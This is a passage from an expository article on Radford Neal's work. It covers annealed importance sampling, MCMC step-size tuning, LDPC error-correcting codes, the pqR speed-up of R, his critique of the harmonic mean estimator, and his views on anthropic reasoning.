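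A simpler remedy is to choose the step size at random, as Neal had recommended for HMC. Grazzi, Livingstone and Riou-Durand (2026), in *On randomized step sizes in Metropolis–Hastings algorithms*, tested this on a Langevin sampler, which is equivalent to HMC with one leapfrog step per proposal. The sampler missed the neck in a run of a million samples with a single tuned step size, but explored it better with random step sizes. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) shows how much the step size has to vary. On an eleven-variable funnel, its adaptive method used steps about 100 times smaller in the neck than in the mouth.

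Results from different papers aren't always comparable, because authors change the definition. *Choosing the right MCMC sampler* (Poppelaars and van Daalen, 2026), a benchmark for astronomers, uses only two variables. Its text gives $v$ a variance of 3, but its formula implies 1. The variance greatly affects how hard the distribution is to sample. In Neal's original, the standard deviation of each $x_i$ varies about 400-fold over the middle 95% of values of $v$, compared with about sevenfold when the variance is 1.

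### Annealed importance sampling

Slice sampling and HMC can both get stuck at one peak of a distribution when the others are far away, and neither directly estimates the normalizing constant, which Bayesians need to compare models. *Annealed Importance Sampling* (Neal 1998; journal version 2001) offers a way to address both problems.

Ordinary importance sampling draws points from a simple distribution and weights them to represent a target distribution. If the simple distribution is proportional to $g$ and the target to $f$, each point gets weight $f(x)/g(x)$. The average weight estimates the ratio of the two normalizing constants. But in many dimensions, a simple distribution is usually a poor match for the target, so a few points get nearly all the weight.

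Annealed importance sampling gets from one to the other through a series of intermediate distributions. Let $f_n$ define the simple distribution and $f_0$ the target. A common choice for the ones in between is

$$f_j(x) = f_0(x)^{\beta_j} f_n(x)^{1-\beta_j}$$

with $\beta_j$ rising from 0 at the simple end to 1 at the target. In a Bayesian problem, $f_n$ is usually the prior and $f_0$ is prior times likelihood, so the data gradually gain influence. Each run draws $x_{n-1}$ from the simple distribution. It then applies an MCMC transition suited to $f_{n-1}$ to get $x_{n-2}$, one suited to $f_{n-2}$ to get $x_{n-3}$, and so on down to $x_0$. The weight of the run is a product of $n$ ratios, one for each step from a distribution to its neighbour:

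$$w = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{f_{j-1}(x_{j-1})}{f_j(x_{j-1})}$$

Consider a case with only two states, A and B, and one intermediate distribution. Let $f_2 = (1, 1)$, $f_1 = (1, 3)$ and $f_0 = (1, 9)$, so the target gives B a probability of 0.9. Each run picks $x_1$ by a fair coin toss. Suppose the transition is perfect and draws $x_0$ exactly from the intermediate distribution, which gives B a probability of 0.75. There are four possible runs:

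| $x_1$ | $x_0$ | Probability | Weight | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.125 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.125 |
| A | B | 0.375 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1.125 |
| B | A | 0.125 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.375 |
| B | B | 0.375 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3.375 |

The last column adds up to 5, which is the average weight and also the true ratio of normalizing constants, 10/2. Although 75% of the runs end in B, weighting them gives B a share of (1.125 + 3.375)/5 = 0.9, which is the correct value.

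A less effective transition would also work. If it did nothing, half the runs would end in A with weight 1 and half in B with weight 9. The average weight would still be 5 and B's share would still be 0.9, but the variance of the weights would rise from 10 to 16.

This may seem surprising, since nobody can usually calculate the probability that a run ends at a given $x_0$. Neal's proof avoids the problem by treating the whole run as a single point in a larger space. With one intermediate distribution, the program generates the pair $(x_1, x_0)$ with probability proportional to $f_2(x_1)\,T_1(x_1, x_0)$, where $T_1(x_1, x_0)$ is the probability that the transition moves from $x_1$ to $x_0$. The target for the pair is the distribution obtained by drawing $x_0$ from the real target and running the transition backwards to get $x_1$. Its probabilities are proportional to

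$$f_0(x_0)\,T_1(x_1, x_0)\,\frac{f_1(x_1)}{f_1(x_0)}$$

Dividing this by the first expression cancels $T_1$ and leaves the weight above. The larger target has the correct distribution for $x_0$ by construction, so we can ignore $x_1$. The same argument works for any number of intermediate distributions.

One of Neal's tests used a six-dimensional distribution with two peaks. One peak, centred at +1 in every dimension, held a third of the probability, and a narrower one at −1 held the other two thirds. Only 27 of 1,000 runs ended at −1. The early distributions gave the narrow peak almost no influence, and by the time later ones gave it more, the runs could no longer cross to it. An unweighted average of the first coordinate would have been close to +1. The weighted estimate was −0.363, with a standard error of 0.107, and the true value is −1/3.

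However, this estimate depended heavily on those 27 runs. Doubling or quadrupling the number of intermediate distributions made little difference, since it didn't increase the number of runs that found the second peak. Neal calculated that with only 100 runs, there was about a 7% chance that none would have found it. The first 100 runs that ended at +1 gave an estimate of 0.992 with a standard error of 0.017. This is badly wrong but looks precise, because a peak that no run has visited can't be detected from the weights.

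When the transitions explore each distribution well, adding intermediate distributions evens out the weights. Neal's analysis suggests that the number needed grows in proportion to the dimension, while the computation needed for ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially. He also used the method to compare two priors for a regression with ten input variables. The data were 1.55 times as probable under a model with Cauchy priors as under one with Gaussian priors, which is only slight evidence for the Cauchy model.

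The physicist Christopher Jarzynski independently published essentially the same method in 1997, as Neal acknowledged. Jarzynski wanted to estimate free energies, which in suitable units are minus the logs of normalizing constants. In machine learning, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Iain Murray used annealed importance sampling in 2008 to estimate how much probability a generative neural network assigns to test data. The method is still used. Campbell cites it as a case where tuning is especially hard, because each distribution in the sequence may need a different step size.

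### Research after retirement

In a 2020 report, Neal showed that the random number used to accept or reject a Metropolis proposal can change steadily from one update to the next instead of being drawn afresh, which helps methods with persistent momentum travel further before they reverse. A 2023 paper with Jeffrey Rosenthal gives elementary proofs about when one reversible chain produces more accurate estimates than another. (A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from any state to any other as often as it moves back.)

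The most recent sampling paper on Neal's University of Toronto publication list is *Modifying Gibbs Sampling to Avoid Self Transitions* (2024). A Gibbs update of a discrete variable often draws the value the variable already had. If a variable equals A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, Gibbs sampling leaves it unchanged 5/9 of the time. A Metropolis update that always proposes the other value leaves it unchanged 1/3 of the time, the minimum possible. In a long run, the Metropolis estimate of A's probability has a third of the variance of the Gibbs estimate.

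It is less obvious how to do this when a variable has more than two values. Peter Peskun proved in 1973 that a reversible method is at least as accurate as another if it makes every move to a different state at least as likely. Some earlier modifications of Gibbs sampling met this condition but didn't always minimize self transitions. Others minimized them but made some moves less likely than Gibbs sampling does, so the theorem didn't apply. Neal's main result is a broader class of reversible methods that are never less accurate than Gibbs sampling in the long run, even when they don't meet Peskun's condition. A modified version of one of these methods also minimizes self transitions. These guarantees assume that the program randomly picks which variable to update.

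Neal also devised non-reversible updates based on slice sampling. He compared the methods on a Potts model (a physics model of interacting discrete variables on a grid), a Bayesian mixture model and a network with unobserved variables. Updating the variables in sequence rather than at random sometimes helped, but making the individual updates non-reversible did not consistently help.

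## Error-correcting codes, the pqR interpreter and public writing

Neal worked on codes before he took up statistics. In 1987 he published "Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression" with Ian Witten and John Cleary, which explained a technique others had invented in the 1970s. Arithmetic coding stores a whole message as one number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a file contains only the letters A and B, and 90% of them are A. The encoder assigns the bottom 90% of the range to A and the top 10% to B, so after a first A the range is 0 to 0.9. A second A narrows it to 0 to 0.81, and a B then narrows it to the top tenth of that, from 0.729 to 0.81. Any number in this final range identifies the message AAB, provided the decoder knows the message's length. One such number is 0.75, which needs only two binary digits (0.11). Probable messages end up with wide ranges, which need few digits. A long file of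 this kind averages about 0.47 bits per letter, whereas the older Huffman method uses at least one bit for each letter unless it groups them.

### Low-density parity-check codes

Compression removes redundancy from a message. Error-correcting codes add redundancy in a controlled form, so that the receiver can repair damage caused by noise.

A simple code might have six bits per block and three parity checks, which require x1+x2+x4, x2+x3+x5 and x1+x3+x6 to be even. The sender chooses the first three bits freely and sets the other three to satisfy the checks, so the message 101 becomes the codeword 101110. If noise flips the second bit, the receiver gets 111110, which fails the first two checks and passes the third. Only bit 2 appears in both failing checks and not in the third, so flipping it is the only single error that explains the result. Errors in both bit 4 and bit 5 would make the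 same checks fail, but if the channel flips 10% of bits, a particular single error is nine times as likely as a particular pair.

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that every noisy channel has a maximum rate for reliable communication, now called the Shannon limit. Approaching this limit requires long blocks, which are hard to decode. Neal writes in *Decoding Received Blocks* that finding the best decoding for a general block code is infeasible once messages exceed about 20 or 30 bits. For 30-bit messages, there are already about a billion possible codewords.

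Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes get around this by using sparse checks. Each bit appears in only a few of them, often three, even if the block has tens of thousands of bits. The decoder passes probabilities back and forth between the bits and the checks instead of searching through codewords.

In the six-bit example, the decoder starts by assuming that each bit has a 90% chance of having arrived correctly. If bit 2 is 0, check 1 holds only when bits 1 and 4 have an even sum. Both arrived as 1, so their sum is even if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Check 1 therefore favours 0 for bit 2 by 0.82 to 0.18, and check 2, which uses bits 3 and 5, favours 0 by the same amount. Combining these with the received value gives 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.067 for a 0 and 0.9 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.029 for a 1, so the probability that bit 2 is 0 rises from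 10% to 70%. For bits 1 and 3, one check favours 0 and the other favours 1, and the two cancel. The other three bits also keep their received values. The most probable values are now 101110, which pass all the checks, so the decoder stops.

If some checks had still failed, the decoder would have run another round with the updated probabilities. What a bit passes to a check leaves out anything that came from that same check, to avoid counting evidence twice. This works perfectly only if the network of bits and checks has no loops. Here bit 1 shares a check with bit 2, bit 2 with bit 3, and bit 3 with bit 1, so evidence can travel around and get counted again. The results are therefore approximate. (Comparing all eight codewords gives an exact probability of 80% that bit 2 is 0.)

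Robert Gallager invented the codes and this decoding algorithm in the early 1960s, but engineers largely forgot them, perhaps because they assumed other codes were better in practice. Neal and David MacKay reinvented Gallager's codes by accident while working on a related family, now called MacKay–Neal codes, which they introduced in "Good Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices" (1995).

In *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes*, MacKay and Neal (1996) tested Gallager's codes on a simulated channel with Gaussian noise, using blocks of about 13,000 to 65,000 bits. They allowed no two bits to share more than one check, and in most of the codes they also removed other short loops. The codes did substantially better than the standard satellite code of the time, even when a second code reinforced it. They came "almost as close to the Shannon limit" as Turbo codes, which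 had astonished the field in 1993. The paper shows this comparison in a graph and gives no figure for the remaining gap. Decoding took about 800 operations per bit regardless of block length, and the decoder detected all of its failures. MacKay and Neal remarked that people could already have thought of these codes and decoded them thirty-five years earlier.

Later researchers got much closer to the limit by varying the number of checks per bit. *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*, by Chung, Forney and colleagues, describes a code that in theory, with extremely long blocks, needs 0.0045 decibels more signal than the limit, or about 0.1% more power. In a simulation with blocks of ten million bits, a somewhat simpler code came within 0.04 decibels of the limit, which is about 1% more power.

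LDPC codes are now used in Wi-Fi, satellite television and the 5G mobile standard. NVIDIA's *Low-Density Parity-Check (LDPC)* documents software for simulating the 5G versions with the same kind of iterative decoding. Neal wrote his own LDPC programs for research and teaching and released them free of charge. Neal (2012) allows anyone to use them for any purpose but warns that he hasn't tested them enough for important applications. His documentation, including *Creating a Parity Check Matrix*, also comes with the source code of WSJT-X, a program that amateur radio operators use to communicate with very weak signals.

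### Making R faster

The interpreter for the statistical language R carries out a program's instructions as it reads them. In August 2010, Neal happened to notice that the expression (a+b)/(a*b) ran faster with curly brackets in place of the round ones, and that a*a was faster than a^2 when a was a long vector. Neal (2014) recalled in *Speed Improvements in pqR* that these differences suggested the interpreter had many inefficiencies that would be easy to remove. For example, every call to the random number generator copied its 625 stored integers.

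Neal wrote patches for these problems. The R Core Team, which maintains the standard version of R, put a few of them into R-2.12.0 but was not interested in most. It did not adopt a small patch that made matrix-vector multiplication five times faster. In June 2013 Neal released his own version, pqR (for "pretty quick" R), based on R-2.15.0.

One of pqR's main improvements is better reference counting. After the instruction B <- A, both names refer to the same block of memory. R copies the block only when the program changes one of them, so it has to track how many names refer to each block. Standard R kept a crude count of zero, one, or two or more, and didn't reduce it when a name moved elsewhere. If A was a matrix of a million numbers, changing B made a necessary copy, but changing A afterwards made an unnecessary one, since no other name still referred to the original. pqR counts up to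 seven and reduces the count when it can, which avoids the second copy.

pqR also skips work that the program doesn't need. A loop over 1:1000 doesn't require a vector holding a thousand integers, only the first and last. To find out whether every value in a vector is missing, pqR can stop at the first one that isn't. It can multiply by the transpose of a matrix without first constructing the transpose.

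With deferred evaluation, pqR records how to compute the results of some numerical operations and postpones the computation. It can then hand the work to "helper threads" on other processor cores while the main thread continues with the program. In (a*b)/(c*d), the two multiplications can run at the same time, and the division can start on the first elements before the multiplications have finished. pqR can also merge operations, computing exp(-v/2), for example, in a single pass through the vector without storing the intermediate results. It merges at most three operations at a time, because Neal compiled all 2,744 permitted sequences in advance.

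Thousands of existing R packages were written to work with finished values, so pqR passes an unfinished result only to code that has requested one. Otherwise, it waits for the computation to finish. It also waits before letting a program change a value that a pending computation still needs.

In the 2014 talk, Neal reported that one helper thread nearly doubled pqR's speed in computing sin(exp(a)) for vectors of 100,000 numbers on a six-core machine. But on a different machine with four cores, the less demanding calculation (a+1.2)*a took about twice as long with a helper as without one in two runs out of three. pqR used rough, hand-set thresholds to decide when to use helpers, and Neal wanted to replace these with automatic tuning.

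Neal (2018), in *New version of pqR, with major speed improvements*, compared a later release of pqR with R-3.5.1, then a recent version of standard R. pqR was 17 times faster at replacing most of the elements of a 20,000-element vector, and almost twice as fast on a more typical series of vector operations. The largest difference came from building a vector of 200,000 numbers by adding one at a time, which took 30.6 seconds in standard R and 0.045 seconds in pqR, a factor of 680. Standard R allocates a new vector for every addition, so it copies about 20 billion numbers in total, and the factor would be larger for a longer vector. Neal chose these operations to illustrate the release, and the gain for a whole program depends heavily on what it does.

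Version 3.1.0 of standard R included some of pqR's improvements, though not most of them. One was a faster way of finding the definitions of standard operators such as "+". The release also contained an experimental reference-counting scheme that the R Core Team had designed itself. Neal called this scheme more general than his own and considered adopting it. Reference counting became the normal method in R 4.0.0, and the R Project (2020) expected it to reduce copying and allow further optimizations.

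The latest release of pqR is dated July 23, 2020, and as of August 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *pqR* recorded no later changes to the project's code. *New version of pqR, with automatic differentiation and arithmetic on lists* (Neal, 2020) describes preliminary versions of both features. Automatic differentiation computes the gradients needed for neural network training and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The main disadvantage of pqR for users is compatibility. It includes many but not all of the changes to standard R since version 2.15.0, and some packages don't work with it.

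### The blog and the harmonic mean

Neal started a blog in August 2008. In *Radford Neal's blog*, Andrew Gelman (2008) quoted Neal's plan to use many of the technical posts to point out flaws in common methods and tools. Neal wrote that researchers should aim to "discard bad ideas quickly, and with minimal effort", and that a blog was much more efficient for this than formal publication. Gelman hoped Neal would also post some positive things, since making a positive contribution is generally harder.

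One of the first posts was "The Harmonic Mean of the Likelihood: Worst Monte Carlo Method Ever". It attacks a popular way of estimating the normalizing constant $p(D)$, also called the marginal likelihood. Michael Newton and Adrian Raftery had proposed the estimator in 1994. It takes draws from the posterior, averages one over the likelihood of each draw, and inverts the result. The justification is a short calculation:

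$$E_{\text{post}}\!\left[\frac{1}{p(D \mid \theta)}\right] = \int \frac{1}{p(D \mid \theta)} \cdot \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}\, d\theta = \frac{1}{p(D)}$$

The likelihood cancels, and the remaining prior integrates to one. The method is tempting because anyone who has run MCMC already has the posterior draws, so the estimate requires almost no extra computation.

The harmonic mean estimator of the marginal likelihood converges to the right answer with enough posterior draws. Neal complained that the number needed will often exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, and that users can easily accept a wildly wrong value without noticing. He argued that the problem should have been obvious within an hour of the method's discovery. Widening a vague prior hardly changes the posterior but can change the marginal likelihood enormously, so posterior draws can't be a good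 guide to the marginal likelihood.

For example, suppose a single measurement of an unknown $\mu$ has Gaussian error with standard deviation 1, and the result is 2. If the prior for $\mu$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the marginal likelihood is 0.039. If the prior's standard deviation is 100, the marginal likelihood is 0.0040, about a tenth as large. The posterior is nearly the same in both cases, with a mean of about 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.

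The missing information is in values of $\mu$ that the posterior almost never produces. Because the likelihood cancels, each region contributes to the average in proportion to its *prior* probability. Values more than 4 away from the measurement contribute about 70% of the average with the narrower prior and about 97% with the wider one. But a sample of 10,000 posterior draws will more likely than not contain no such values. The estimate will then be roughly 0.13 under either prior, which is about three times too high for the narrower prior and thirty times too high for the wider one. An occasional extreme draw makes the estimate jump. The average has infinite variance in this example, so the usual standard error is not a reliable measure of the estimate's accuracy.

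Neal had raised this objection as soon as the method appeared, according to Astro-Informatics' *Harmonic mean estimator*, which warns that the estimator can "fail catastrophically". The statistician Christian Robert, who blogs as Xi'an, rejected the idea that a few abnormal draws were to blame in *Another harmonic mean approximation*, and credited Neal with showing that the bad behaviour is normal and easy to explain. Robert wrote in *Harmonic means, again again* (2012) that the estimator did "extremely poorly" in a comparison of methods.

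The underlying identity is still useful if the reciprocal of the likelihood is replaced by $\varphi(\theta)$ divided by the product of the prior and the likelihood, where $\varphi$ is a probability distribution concentrated well within the region of high posterior density. The average is still $1/p(D)$, but it no longer depends on values that the sampler never visits. In an earlier comparison that Robert recalled in the same post, a version based on a Gaussian approximation to the posterior came second to importance sampling. Annealed importance sampling avoids the original problem differently, by moving gradually from the prior to the posterior.

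Neal has also written about public questions, and R-bloggers, a site that republishes posts about R, lists several of these posts. In two from December 2015, he asked what we can learn about climate change from temperature records and whether there had been a "pause" in global warming. In 2020 he published a four-part critique of a *Science* paper in which Stephen Kissler and colleagues projected how the virus that causes COVID-19 would spread after the pandemic. He began by trying to reproduce the results, then examined the data on related coronaviruses, the estimates of how fast they spread, and the modelling of seasons and immunity.

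### Anthropic reasoning

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Neal argues against the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity is likelier to die out early than ordinary evidence suggests. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 100 billion or 100 trillion, with equal probability, and you are roughly the 60 billionth. If you reason as though you were a random pick from all humans, your place in the order is 1,000 times as probable under the smaller total, and the probability of the larger one falls from 1/2 to about 0.001. Neal considers this absurd, mainly because the answer depends on who counts as human. He proposes conditioning on the fact that someone with all your memories and other knowledge exists, but not on the fact that you are that person. Such a person is equally likely to have appeared by now whether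 humanity dies out soon or colonizes the galaxy, and people born much later would have different memories, so the probability stays at 1/2. One objection is that this rule favours theories with more observers, since they make it likelier that someone has your exact memories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised this problem for a related principle, imagining a presumptuous philosopher who is almost certain that the universe has ten trillion intelligent species rather than ten, whatever the experiments show. Neal replies that if the two theories differ only in how densely observers are spread through a universe of the same size, favouring the denser one is correct. If they differ in the size of the universe, he argues, the example supports no clear conclusion and so gives no reason to reject his rule.
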